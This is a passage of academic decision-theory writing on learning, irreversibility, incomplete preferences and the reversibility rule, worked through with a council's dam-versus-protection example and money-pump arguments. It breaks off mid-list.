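The argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether the council builds the dam, and for choices where benefits rise linearly with the amount developed. But many decisions are about amounts, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit. A country's emissions today affect its future welfare directly as well as limiting its future choices, and the prospect of better information may lead it to emit more.

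In 1980 Larry Epstein gave a general condition for whether a country that expects better information should emit less today. It depends on how the effect of one extra unit of emissions on expected future welfare varies with beliefs about the damage. Better information makes later beliefs more extreme, because people who learn a lot end up surer one way or the other. If the effect is a concave function of beliefs, its average over these more extreme beliefs is lower, so the country should emit less. If the function is convex, the average is higher and the country should emit more.

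Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not apply. They added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model of the climate and the economy. For most of the parameter values they tried, the best policy was to cut emissions less today if people expected to learn more about the damage than if they expected to learn nothing.

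Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when this happens. In their model, people consume a free product that may turn out to be toxic. They consume c₁ now and c₂ later, and a fraction δ of what they consume now is still doing harm later. Each unit of exposure then causes an unknown amount of damage *x*. Before choosing c₂, people see some evidence *y* about *x*, and they choose both amounts to maximise

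u(c₁) + E[ max E[ v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | y ] ],

where u and v measure how well off people are in each period, and the maximum is over c₂. The question is whether people who expect better evidence should consume less now.

Two effects pull in opposite directions. With better evidence, people will manage the product better later, so they can expect to be better off and can afford to consume more now. But they will also respond more strongly to whatever the evidence turns out to be, which makes their future less predictable and gives them a reason to hold back. Economists call a person prudent if they save more when their future income becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that holding back wins, for small risks and for risks with two possible outcomes, exactly when prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

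P ≥ 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

In a common family of welfare functions, relative risk aversion is a single number, γ. At consumption level c, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is 1 or less, which is a demanding requirement. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and say that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds. When γ is exactly 1, learning makes no difference, and they suggest this may help explain why learning had little effect on policy in several well-known climate models in which γ is 1.

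Gollier and colleagues then added irreversibility by ruling out negative consumption in the second period, so that people could not remove toxic product faster than it decays. In their simulations with γ = 0.5, moving from no information to the best information they considered cut present consumption from 10 to 4. With the irreversibility constraint, it fell below 2. With γ = 2 and no constraint, better information raised present consumption. With the constraint, more information lowered consumption at some levels of learning and raised it at others. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that, because of effects like these, the advice to keep more flexibility under more uncertainty has "a weak economic basis".

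Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think this goes too far. They argue that the condition of Gollier and colleagues is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary, because it relies on Epstein's theorem, which itself gives only a sufficient condition. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gollier and colleagues ask when *every* improvement in information leads to more caution. If their condition fails, some improvement will lead to less, but not necessarily the one an agent expects. Narain and colleagues also think the effect fails only in special cases that are probably not important in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one such case, in which people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time. This case is hard to dismiss, because a high γ in the model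 of Gollier and colleagues implies that reluctance.

None of this changes the valley calculation, which concerns two fixed projects. It would matter if the council were choosing how high to build the dam.

### Precaution as a sunk cost

In Arrow and Fisher's problem only development is permanent. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied what happens when precaution is permanent too. A country that expects to learn about climate damage may want to emit less in the meantime, in case the damage is lasting. It may also want to spend less on pollution control, in case the damage turns out to be slight and the equipment is wasted. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports an earlier three-period model of Kolstad's in which pollution never decays. In that model, faster learning lowered initial emissions if pollution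 controls involved no sunk costs, but could raise or lower them if the costs were even partly sunk.

Pindyck's own model shows how strongly sunk costs can favour delay. The policy is to end emissions for good, and its whole cost is sunk. The damage that each unit of pollution does per year moves up and down at random, and does not depend on how much pollution has already built up. An ordinary cost–benefit test would approve the policy once this damage reached a certain level. Pindyck shows that society should hold out until it reaches *b*/(*b* − 1) times that level. If the damage has no upward or downward trend,

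b = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where *r* is the discount rate and σ measures how much the damage fluctuates from year to year. With a discount rate of 4% and fluctuations of 20% a year, *b* is 2, so the damage has to be twice as high as the ordinary test requires. If the fluctuations are 40%, it has to be about 3.7 times as high. A reader who knew only that the damage was lasting and uncertain would probably have guessed that both facts were reasons to act sooner.

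One way to avoid the problem is to make precautions easier to withdraw. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which describes a numerical model of the climate and the economy, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

The council has the same difficulty if protecting the valley means buying out its farms. It would not recover the full purchase price, and the farmers might not return. Build and Protect would then both be commitments, and quasi-option value would give the council a reason to wait but not to prefer protection.

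### If no ranking ever comes

In all these models, the agent can eventually rank the options. The agent may not know at first what a forest is worth or what a widget will sell for, but will know which option is best after finding out. E[max] averages the value of the best option over the possible outcomes, so it is meaningful only if there is a best option once all the facts are known.

Suppose the gap in the council's ranking is permanent, so that at the end of the year its values still permit every *w* from 0.25 to 0.75. A late dam, at (9, −1), is one point worse than a prompt one on every weighting, and late protection is one point worse than prompt protection. Waiting has brought no benefit to offset that loss, so whichever option the council chooses, it would have done better to choose it a year earlier.

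Waiting is still a mistake even if the council does not yet know which option it will choose. If it plans to toss a coin at the end of the year, its expected score is 4 on every weighting, whereas tossing the coin now would give 5. Sen's test does not reveal this mistake if the only immediate choices on the list are Build and Protect. Waiting and then tossing scores 4, compared with 2.5 for Build when *w* is 0.25 and 2.5 for Protect when *w* is 0.75, so neither option beats it on every weighting. An immediate coin toss does, so a council that uses Sen's test should include random choices among its options before it decides that waiting is unbeaten.

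Usually the council will not know whether the gap is permanent. Say there is a chance *s* that its judgement will settle, at 0.25 or 0.75 with equal odds. Compared with an immediate coin toss, waiting gains 1.5 points if the judgement settles and loses 1 point if it does not, so waiting is worthwhile only if *s* is more than 40%.

This last calculation assumes that a point on one weighting is worth as much as a point on another. The assumption is harmless in Arrow and Fisher's problem, where the owner is uncertain about facts and can measure every benefit in money, but the council in the valley is uncertain about its values. Somebody who thinks that livelihoods and wilderness are incomparable might well deny that 7.5 points to a council that mostly cares about jobs equal 7.5 points to one that mostly cares about rivers. The loss from waiting under permanent incomparability occurs within each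 weighting separately, so the argument against waiting doesn't depend on this assumption and is more secure than the argument for it.

Waiting a year may be useful even if it never brings a complete ranking, because reflection might narrow the range of weights. If the council could rule out every weight below 0.55, the dam would win on all the weights that remained. This is a good reason to wait, but only if the council has a particular line of thought to pursue or evidence to collect.

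Waiting might also bring a new option. Suppose engineers find a way to generate power without flooding the valley, which would score (9, 9) now or (8, 8) after a year's wait. Even after the delay, it beats both Build and Protect on every permissible weighting, so the council can choose it without deciding how to weigh jobs against wilderness. If the chance of this is *t*, and the council tosses a coin if nothing turns up, waiting has an expected score of 8*t* + 4(1 − *t*). This beats tossing the coin now if *t* is above 25%. Waiting beats both Build and Protect on every permissible weighting only if *t* is above 87.5%, and few councils could justify that much confidence in an invention they have not seen.

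The council's values might simply change, perhaps after an election. This is a weaker reply, because a change of values is not always an improvement. If the new council cares more about jobs because it has heard from people who lost theirs, the old council may regard the new one's judgement as better informed. But if the change came from low turnout in the villages upstream, the old council has no reason to give up a point so that the new one can overrule it. The figure of 7.5 for choosing later counts both changes as gains, because it scores each choice by the values held when the choice is made.

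### Turning down free information

Fisher's proof that quasi-option value is never negative applies to agents who maximise a single expected value, but agents with incomplete rankings may follow other rules. One popular rule is to find each option's lowest expected value across the permissible probabilities and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that an agent who follows this rule may refuse information that costs nothing.

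A simplified version of his example uses a fair coin and an urn of red and black balls. All the agent knows about the urn is that the share of red balls, *p*, lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Somebody tosses the coin and draws a ball without showing the agent either result. The agent can take 4 points for certain or accept a bet that gives 10 points if the coin landed heads. The bet has an expected value of 5 points whatever is in the urn, so the agent prefers it.

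Before the agent chooses, a bystander offers to say whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the ball is red, so the chance of heads is now *p*; otherwise it is 1 − *p*. Either way, the chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, so the bet's worst case drops to 1 point and the agent takes the certain 4.

The agent can predict that it will take a bet worth 5 points if it doesn't hear the answer, and will end up with 4 points if it does, whatever the answer is. So it asks the bystander to keep quiet, and would give up as much as 1 point to avoid hearing the answer.

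An agent with a single estimate of *p* never has this problem. If it thinks that *p* is 0.7, the bet is worth 7 points after a match and 3 after a mismatch. It bets after a match and takes the certain 4 points after a mismatch, which gives it 5.5 points on average instead of 5. Levi's test allows the agent to choose either option after either answer, because the bet comes first on some permissible values of *p* and the certain payment comes first on others. The agent could stick with the bet and lose nothing by listening, but the test does not require it to.

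## Whether the rule restores a complete ranking

When an agent's values don't rank two options, it may take either but still has to take one. Under the reversibility rule, it takes the more reversible option. One objection is that if the rule decides every unranked pair, the agent seems to have a complete ranking after all, so the options cannot have been incomparable.

### Three charges

The objection combines three charges:

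- The rule makes choice complete. Whatever options the agent faces, it has one to take.
- The agent's choices reveal a complete preference. Somebody who watched it choose could write down a full ranking that fits everything it did.
- An agent that follows the rule is asserting that the more flexible option is better.

The rule would contradict incomparability only if it implied that the chosen option was better. It can always select an option without implying this, because an agent can regard two options as incomparable and still pick one. A council that tosses a coin between Build and Protect always reaches a decision, but this doesn't show that it thinks the chosen option is better.

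An observer could still mistake the rule for a strong preference for wilderness. If the council chooses Protect over Build because a later council can lift the protection, it will switch to Build only if the dam's livelihood score rises from 10 to above 30. But if the dam were easier to undo, the same council would choose Build, and would switch to Protect only if Protect's wilderness score rose above 30. The observer might then decide that the council values openness, and try to work out how many points openness is worth. The removable plant example below shows that this can fail.

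A willingness to postpone is a better clue to what the agent thinks. The dissertation *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness* assumes that a person is indecisive between two options if, and only if, she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either now. On this assumption, keeping options open is evidence of a gap in her ranking. The test works for gaps that can be resolved, but it would miss a council that knew its gap was permanent, because such a council has no reason to postpone.

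### A removable plant

Suppose engineers offer the council a removable power plant that scores (9, 0). It brings almost as many jobs as the dam and spoils the valley just as much while it stands, but a contractor can dismantle it in a season, so it is the most open option. Protect comes next, because lifting the protection takes a long legal process, and Build comes last. The council uses the rule as a tie-breaker, consulting openness only when its values give no ranking.

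| Choice | Ranking by values | Council's pick |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or Protect | None: the plant scores higher only when *w* is above about 0.53 | Plant, as more open |
| Protect or Build | None: Build scores higher only when *w* is above 0.5 | Protect, as more open |
| Build or plant | Build scores higher on every weighting | Build, as better |

The council picks the plant over Protect, Protect over Build, and Build over the plant. These choices run in a circle, so no ranking fits them. (They may also expose the council to a money pump if it faces the pairs one after another.)

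The council can stop cycling by comparing all the options at once. It discards every option that another beats, then chooses whichever of the rest keeps the most choices open. When all three options are available, it discards the plant because Build, the permanent dam, beats it, then chooses Protect over Build. Without the dam, nothing beats the plant, so the council chooses the plant over Protect. If it had voted for the plant and then learned that the dam was also feasible, it would switch to protecting the valley, even though it would not choose the dam.

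The council's choices violate a principle that economists call property α. Under this principle, an agent that chooses an option from a set should also choose it from any subset that contains it. The council chooses Protect from all three options but not when the only options are Protect and the plant. An agent that always takes the top option in a fixed complete ranking never violates property α, because removing other options cannot push the top one down. So no complete ranking of the three options would produce the council's choices, and the charge that the rule reveals a complete preference is false in this case.

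### When the circle appears

If every two options differ in openness, any circle of three under the rule consists of a better option, a worse but more open one, and a third that the council ranks against neither and whose openness lies between theirs. Each step in the circle rests on either values or openness. The steps cannot all rest on openness, because the order of openness has no circles. Two or more cannot rest on values, because if the council prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and the third step cannot lead from C back to A. So exactly one step rests on values. Longer circles always contain a circle of three, since the rule settles every pair.

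These conditions are all common. Flexibility usually requires giving something up, so a worse option is often more open than a better one. The more options an agent has, the more likely it is that a third option falls between these two.

Whether the rule gives the council a consistent ranking can depend on how quickly the protection could be legally lifted. If lifting it were quicker than dismantling the plant, Protect would be the most open option, and the ranking would be Protect, Build, plant. If nobody could ever lift the protection, and Protect came below even the dam in openness, the ranking would be Build, plant, Protect.

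A safer way to avoid circular rankings is to use an order of openness that never places a worse option above a better one, because the rule then agrees with that order on every pair. But such an order has to count a permanent dam as more open than a plant that a contractor can remove in a season, so it fits the council's values but no longer measures openness. Measures that weigh later options by their value also use the council's values, but they apply them only to what remains available later, so they can still place the plant above the dam.

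The main difficulty with using the rule as a tie-breaker is that choices based on an honest measure of openness may not fit any coherent ranking. The council can adjust the measure until they do, which completes the ranking, but then the council has supplied the missing comparisons itself.

Someone might reply that the plant was never worse than the dam, because being removable is itself a merit. This gives openness a weight in every comparison, like the earlier bonus for Protect. If the council accepts a range of weights, Build and the plant may also become unranked, and the council will need another tie-breaker. If it settles on a single large weight, it may get a ranking, but only by asserting that the more open option is better, which contradicts incomparability.

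### Kreps and the taste for larger menus

Most economists who study flexibility don't encounter this circularity, because they start with an agent who can already rank every menu. The standard model comes from Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). His theorem on indirect utility, mentioned earlier, described an agent who values a menu only for its best option. Such an agent never strictly prefers a menu of two options to each option alone. Kreps wanted to allow for this preference, since people often reserve a table at the restaurant with the longer menu before they know what they will feel like eating.

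He kept the assumption that the ranking of menus is complete and transitive, and added two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. And if adding the options in B to menu A makes no difference, then adding them must still make no difference after A has grown by some further options. Kreps proved that a ranking of menus drawn from a finite set of options meets these conditions exactly when some formula of the following kind represents it:

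V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s),

where the maximum is over the options x in A. Each s is a "state" of the agent's future tastes, and u(x, s) is how good x would be in that state. The agent behaves as if it expects to learn its tastes and then take the best thing on the menu.

The calculation for the valley in which the council waits for its judgement to settle has this form. If the two states are *w* = 0.25 and *w* = 0.75, a menu with only Build is worth 2.5 + 7.5 = 10, and so is a menu with only Protect. A menu with both is worth 7.5 + 7.5 = 15. A council that knows the states can calculate the value of flexibility from them, whereas Kreps starts from choices among menus and infers states that would explain those choices.

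But Build alone and Protect alone are equal in this model, at 10 each, and they pass none of the tests for incomparability. If Build is raised to (11, 0), its menu is worth 2.75 + 8.25 = 11, which is more than Protect's 10, so a small improvement breaks the tie. Kreps's agent is unsure of its future tastes but has no gap in its present ranking, so its preference for flexibility cannot have filled one.

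Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, reintroduces incompleteness by giving the agent two rankings. The first is a "mental" preference over single options, which nobody else can observe and which may be incomplete. It places one option above another only if every utility function in some set ranks them that way. The second is a complete preference over menus, which the agent shows by choosing. Koida links the two with a condition he calls dominance consistency, under which adding an option makes a menu strictly better exactly when nothing already on the menu, and no lottery over what is on it, is at least as good as the new option in the mental ranking.

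For example, if the council can already choose between Build and Protect, adding the small dam at (4.9, 4.9) is worth nothing, because a coin toss between the other two averages 5 on every weighting. Adding a compromise that scores (6, 6) would be worth something, because it beats any lottery between Build and Protect when *w* is 0.5. Koida proves that, given this condition and some standard ones, both rankings are based on the same set of utility functions, so the same disagreements leave single options unranked and make larger menus attractive.

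Koida's result shows that preferences can be complete in behaviour but incomplete in the mind. If the council must choose between a menu containing only Build and one containing only Protect, it will reveal a preference or an indifference between them, even though its mental ranking contains neither. Koida proves that the mental ranking always carries over to these one-option menus but that the reverse fails, so the mental ranking can't always be inferred from behaviour. He adds that the two rankings may belong to different people, or that the mental one may be incomplete because the members of a group disagree, as they do on most councils.

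### "Whenever in doubt, don't commit"

*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (Pejsachowicz and Toussaert, 2017) contains the reversibility rule almost word for word. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert study an agent who follows what they call Cautious Deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." The agent has an underlying incomplete ranking of menus and a complete ranking that governs its choices. They ask when the complete ranking could result from applying this rule to the incomplete one.

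They assume that the ranking behind the agent's choices meets two common conditions. Continuity means that a tiny change to a menu can't cause a large change in its rank. Independence means that if the agent prefers one menu to another, it still does after a lottery mixes each with the same third menu in the same proportion. Under these conditions, even the slightest indecision forces the agent to prefer flexibility everywhere, including where it has no doubts.

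This is surprising, because people have good reasons to want smaller menus. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) reviews models in which a smaller menu protects the agent from temptation or regret. Suppose a council is in doubt about the valley and also fears that a future budget crisis will tempt it to sell the town park. On the theorem's assumptions, if the council handles any doubt about the valley by Cautious Deferral, it cannot strictly prefer the smaller menu that rules out selling the park. Independence is probably the condition to suspect, since it ties the agent's behaviour in one area to its behaviour in every other.

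The theorem supports the charge of completeness less than it may seem to. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert assume a complete ranking and show what it must look like if the rule explains it, so they do not show that the rule produces one. The theorem does not apply to the council with the removable plant, because the council has no consistent ranking.

Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, trace the result to another assumption, that the agent's doubts will clear up if it keeps its options open. They use Sen's distinction between resolvable and permanent incomparability. If two options are resolvably incomparable, the agent prefers a menu with both to either one alone. If they are permanently incomparable, it prefers either one alone to a menu with both, because it foresees a painful choice that it can't justify. An agent can then want flexibility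 for some pairs and smaller menus for others.

The idea that a permanent gap makes a menu *worse* goes further than the earlier argument about delay, in which the council lost a point on each scale by waiting. It implies that the council would rather be handed a dam than choose between a dam and a protected valley, even if choosing took no time. Arlegi and colleagues assume this aversion and work out its consequences. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (2012) gets a similar result from a different fear, that an agent who is still undecided at the end will pick whichever serious candidate turns out to be worst. If the two weights were equally likely, a council with this fear would value Build alone at 5 but the menu of Build and Protect at only 2.5, because either choice could turn out to be the wrong one.

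Difficulties start when an option is resolvably incomparable with some items on a menu and permanently incomparable with others. Arlegi and colleagues offer two rules for such cases. Under the stricter rule, a single permanent gap is enough to make adding the option harmful. The milder rule ignores options the agent would never choose, as a vegetarian ignores whether she prefers chicken to turkey, but it leaves some cases undecided. Suppose the council can choose between Build and the small dam, and expects to be able to rank them eventually. It is considering adding Protect, which it expects to rank against the small dam but never against Build. The milder rule does not determine whether this makes the menu better or worse. Arlegi and colleagues accept that rankings of menus under either rule may be incomplete or cyclic. If they are right, an agent that takes both kinds of incomparability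 seriously may have gaps in its ranking of menus too, and the reversibility rule will have moved the problem from options to menus.

### Caution as a way to fill the gaps

A similar result about uncertain facts helps show where the extra comparisons in a completion come from. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent who accepts several probability distributions and has two preferences. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right. In the model, this means that one option has at least as high an expected value as the other under every accepted distribution, so this preference is usually incomplete. A preference is subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong, and this one must be complete because the agent must eventually act.

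Two conditions connect them. Consistency requires the agent to keep every objectively rational preference. Caution requires the agent to count a sure option as at least as good as an uncertain one whenever the uncertain one is not objectively at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given standard conditions on each preference, the complete preference must then rank options by their lowest expected value. This rule led the agent with the urn to turn down free information. They also give a stronger version of Caution, Default to Certainty, under which the agent *strictly* prefers the sure option in such cases. With this version, the only other assumptions they need about the complete preference are that it is transitive and continuous.

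This closely parallels the reversibility rule, with certainty in place of openness. But the council with the removable plant doesn't get a consistent ranking. The cautious agent does, because lowest expected value always agrees with the incomplete ranking. If one option does better than another on every distribution, its lowest value can't be lower. Openness can disagree with the incomplete ranking. It places the plant above Build, even though the lowest value across the council's weightings is 2.5 for Build and 2.25 for the plant. If we replace certainty with openness in Default to Certainty and keep Consistency, the removable plant shows that no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both.

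The same incomplete preference can be completed in more than one way. Gilboa and colleagues describe Caution as a demanding condition and the resulting rule as extreme, and they mention other ways to complete the preference, including settling on a single probability distribution. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020), a cautious condition leads an agent to rank options by their lowest expected value, and an opposite condition by their highest. Valenzuela-Stookey (2020), in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, derives a "Cautious" and a "Reckless" ranking for people who find complicated gambles hard to compare. The cautious person values a complicated gamble as highly as the best simple gamble that it is sure to match or beat, and the reckless person values it as highly as the worst simple gamble that is sure to match or beat it.

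So a completion partly reflects an attitude that the agent has added to its values. The council's attitude to openness could play the same role. Its choices would then reflect how it handles doubt, and an observer would be wrong to read them as a judgement about jobs and rivers.

### Levi's defence of tie-breaking

Isaac Levi responds to the dilemma by accepting that the choices fit no ranking. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999), a rational agent chooses in two stages. The agent first rules out every option that does not rank highest on at least one permissible weighting. If several options remain, the agent may then use a secondary criterion. Levi's usual example is security, which means taking the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

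He illustrates this with two gambles and the option to refuse both. The first gamble wins $55 in one state of the world and loses $45 in the other, and the second does the reverse. Refusing pays nothing. The agent accepts every probability from 0 to 1 for the first state. Whatever the probability, at least one gamble has an expected value of $5 or more, so refusing never has the highest expected value and the agent must gamble. But if only one gamble is available, refusing has the highest expected value on some probabilities, so both options pass. An agent that cares about security then refuses a gamble that it could have chosen when all three options were available.

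Levi acknowledges that this violates property α, as the removable plant does, and thinks such violations should be expected when the agent's judgements are indeterminate. All three options are incomparable, so the agent's choices reveal no ranking of them, and Levi does not claim that, in the choice among three, refusing is worse than gambling or the two gambles are equal. The agent turns to security only when its beliefs cannot narrow the choice further, so a concern for security does not add a pessimistic probability to those beliefs.

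Levi does not require agents to use security, and he says they might use other secondary criteria instead. Openness could be one such criterion, and a council that used it this way would make its choices complete without revealing a complete preference or claiming that the more open option is better.

"Tie-breaker" isn't quite the right name for such a criterion. Levi (2004) notes in *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict* that when two options are equally good, the agent chooses for the best whichever it takes, so how it picks doesn't matter. That isn't true of Build and Protect, which differ by 5 points when *w* is 0.25 or 0.75. Levi also describes secondary criteria as expressing a secondary aspect of the agent's goals and values, so Chang's complaint against Raz applies here too. Levi gives no general account of which values should be used only when the others don't decide the choice.

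Katie Steele accepts only part of this defence. In *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007), she discusses the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. She finds good reasons to represent belief with a set of probabilities, which means giving up the requirement that preferences be complete. This makes the usual Ellsberg choices permissible, but it doesn't explain why anyone would positively prefer them. To explain the preference, Levi adds security as a tie-breaker, which he treats as an innocuous addition. Steele finds a rule of this kind very plausible but argues that it breaks with expected utility theory more seriously than giving up completeness does.

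The valley example gives some idea of how serious the break can be. Suppose the removable plant scores (9.9, 0). The dam beats it by less than a tenth of a point on every weighting, so the council builds the dam and gives up all the plant's flexibility. Now suppose the plant scores only (3.4, 0) and the alternative is Protect. At *w* = 0.75 the plant is ahead by 2.55 to 2.5, and at *w* = 0.25 it is behind by 0.85 to 7.5. The two are therefore unranked, and the council takes the plant for its flexibility. The council will risk losing more than 6 points for flexibility in the second choice but won't accept a loss of less than a tenth of a point for it in the first. Under expected utility theory, flexibility would trade against other goods at some fixed rate, and no such rate exists here. Someone can give up completeness without being committed to choices like these.

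### The second worst option

Levi's defence also affects which options reach the tie-breaker. Suppose the council could let the valley on a rolling lease to a company that runs a few small turbines and leaves most of the land alone. The lease scores (4, 4), and the council can end it at a month's notice and then either build or protect. The lease is more open than the plant, Protect or Build. If the alternatives are Build and Protect, the lease looks like the natural choice for a council that wants to keep its options open.

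The lease scores 4 on every weighting, which is more than Build when *w* is below 0.4 and more than Protect when *w* is above 0.6. It is therefore unbeaten, so it stays on the list under Sen's test and the tie-breaker selects it. But the better of Build and Protect always scores at least 5, so the lease is not the best option on any weighting. Levi's test removes it before the council asks about openness, and the council then chooses Protect.

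Levi defends this result in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006). He imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on a war policy. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and leaving at once last, and Tony ranks them in the opposite order. They share the same values but disagree about probabilities. Each man's best option is worth 1 to him and his worst is worth 0. If both rate the phased withdrawal below 0.5, closer to their worst option than to their best, Levi calls it "second worst". Any average of their two views then also rates it below 0.5 and rates at least one of the extreme policies at 0.5 or more. Levi prohibits the phased withdrawal in this case because no view between George's and Tony's ranks it first. If both rate it at 0.5 or above, some view between theirs ranks it at least equal first, and he permits it.

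The lease is second worst in this sense. When *w* is 0.75, it is 1.5 points above Protect and 3.5 points below Build. When *w* is 0.25, it is 1.5 points above Build and 3.5 points below Protect. A lease scoring (6, 6) would pass, because it comes first when *w* is 0.5. Sen's test treats the two leases alike, since each is unranked against both Build and Protect. Levi objects that a test that only compares options in pairs discards information about how far apart they are. He compares choosing an option that comes first on no permissible view to believing a proposition that one has already ruled out.

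The drawback of Levi's two tiers is that what the agent may do depends heavily on which other options are available. Levi points out that a second worst option is permitted in a choice against either extreme alone but prohibited in a choice against both. The council could choose the lease over Build alone or over Protect alone, but not when all three are available. This is a serious problem for the reversibility rule because flexible options are often compromises that do moderately badly on every scale. The two tiers protect the rule from the objection that it ranks incomparable options, but they also exclude many of the options it would otherwise choose.

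Sen and Levi disagree about the lease only if the council does not have the option of tossing a coin. A toss between Build and Protect would beat the lease, just as it beat waiting under a permanent gap, so Sen's test would exclude the lease too. Levi reports that the statistician Peter Walley, who favours the test of unbeaten options, thinks it reasonable to assume that such lotteries are available, in which case the two tests agree. Levi thinks that choices where they are available are the exception. A council that must give the public reasons for its decision may well be unable to say that it tossed a coin.

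If the council expects to learn something during the lease that could settle its choice, the lease's score of (4, 4) should include the expected gain, as Wait's score did. That may raise the score above 5 on every weighting that matters, and the lease would then pass both tests. Levi's test excludes the lease only if it still falls short after the council has counted everything it expects to gain from choosing later. A defender of the rule who still wants the lease in that case has to explain what the remaining flexibility is good for.

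## Repeated choices: exploitation and endless postponement

An agent can make a series of choices that each seem reasonable and still end up worse off than if it had done nothing. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump and use it to argue that the preferences behind it are irrational. They often make this argument against incomplete rankings, and a separate money pump can be constructed against the reversibility rule.

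### A loss the agent may avoid

Suppose the council holds a permit for the dam, and a licensing agency offers to exchange it for a protection order at no charge. The council's values do not rank the two, so it may accept. The agency then offers to exchange the order for the dam permit, for a fee that lowers the council's outcome by 0.1 on each scale. Protection at (0, 10) and the dam at (9.9, −0.1) are also unranked, so the council may accept again. It then holds the same permit it started with but is worse off by 0.1 on each scale.

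In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this pump "non-forcing" because the agent may also refuse at either step. An exploiter who tried it might only exchange one permit for another. Gustafsson still thinks it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.

The loss can occur without an exploiter. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden in which a traveller has two boxes, one containing tickets for a safari and the other tickets for a scuba holiday. On Monday she puts $50 in one box, and on Tuesday she takes one box home. The holidays are incomparable, and adding $50 to one does not make it better than the other, so it is permissible for her to take the box without the money. She then has $50 less than if she had put the money in that box on Monday. Bradley's solution is to deny that an option is permissible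 just because no other option is better.

The reversibility rule also excludes this. If only the scuba tickets are refundable, the traveller has to choose scuba on Tuesday, so on Monday she can work out where to put the money. A council that has exchanged the dam for protection will not pay to go back, because the dam leaves fewer options open. When these are the only two options, the rule prevents the loss.

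### Three swaps that the rule requires

The removable plant changes this by making the council's choices circular. Suppose the agency offers three swaps in turn, each for a fee of 0.1 on both scales.

| Swap | Council gives up | Council receives | Why it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for Protect | (10, 0) | (−0.1, 9.9) | Unranked, and Protect is more open |
| Protect for plant | (−0.1, 9.9) | (8.8, −0.2) | Unranked, and the plant is more open |
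| Plant for Build | (8.8, −0.2) | (9.7, −0.3) | Build is better on every weighting |

The council ends with the dam permit and 0.3 less on each scale. The rule required it to accept every swap, so this pump is forcing. Past fees lower every option's score equally and do not affect the comparisons, so the council will repeat the cycle as often as the agency likes.

The agency could also charge far more. On each scale, the council would give up almost 5 points for the first swap, almost 4.25 for the second and almost 0.25 for the third. A single round could therefore lower each score by nearly 9.5 points, when the dam's livelihood score is only 10. The first two fees can be so high because the tie-breaker allows any loss that leaves the options unranked.

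### Remembering what it turned down

A simple reply is that the council should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the dam at (10, 0), it would refuse the plant at (8.8, −0.2), which is worse than the dam on every weighting. It would keep the protection order, having paid one fee. The council can still use the reversibility rule to choose among the options this restriction allows.

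But the result now depends on where the council starts. If it starts with protection, it swaps to the plant and then to the dam. It refuses only the third swap, which would return it to protection minus the fees, so it ends with the dam at (9.8, −0.2). This is not a sure loss, because the dam and protection are unranked. Yet even with the restriction, the council has paid two fees to exchange protection for a less open option, which the rule would have forbidden as a single swap.

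The restriction also makes choices depend on options that are no longer available. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* treats this as the sunk-cost fallacy. It describes three plausible principles that conflict:

- Knowingly following a sequence of choices to a worse outcome is less rational than following one that avoids this.
- One sequence can be more rational than another only if some of its individual choices are.
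- The rationality of a choice depends only on the options available at the time.

Two histories can lead to the same choice between A and B. In one, the agent has given up a better version of A, so the first two principles count against taking A. In the other, it has given up a better version of B, so they count against taking B. By the third principle, the history should make no difference. The paper rejects the first principle and concludes that an agent can pump itself without being less rational. That conclusion is easier to accept when the agent may stop at any point than when its own rule requires it to keep paying without limit.

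### Looking ahead

If the council knows all three swaps in advance, it can reason backwards from the third. It would exchange the plant for the dam at that point, so accepting the second swap would leave it with a dam at (9.7, −0.3). Protection is more open than that dam, so the council refuses the second swap and keeps protection. It avoids the sure loss while following the reversibility rule throughout.

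Foresight does not always help, however. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, present a pump that works against agents who have circular preferences and look ahead. In the valley, a pump of this kind starts with the council holding the dam permit. The agency makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay a fee of 0.1 on each scale and keep the dam permit.
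2. Exchange the permit for the removable plant, free of charge.
3. Exchange the permit for protection, free of charge.

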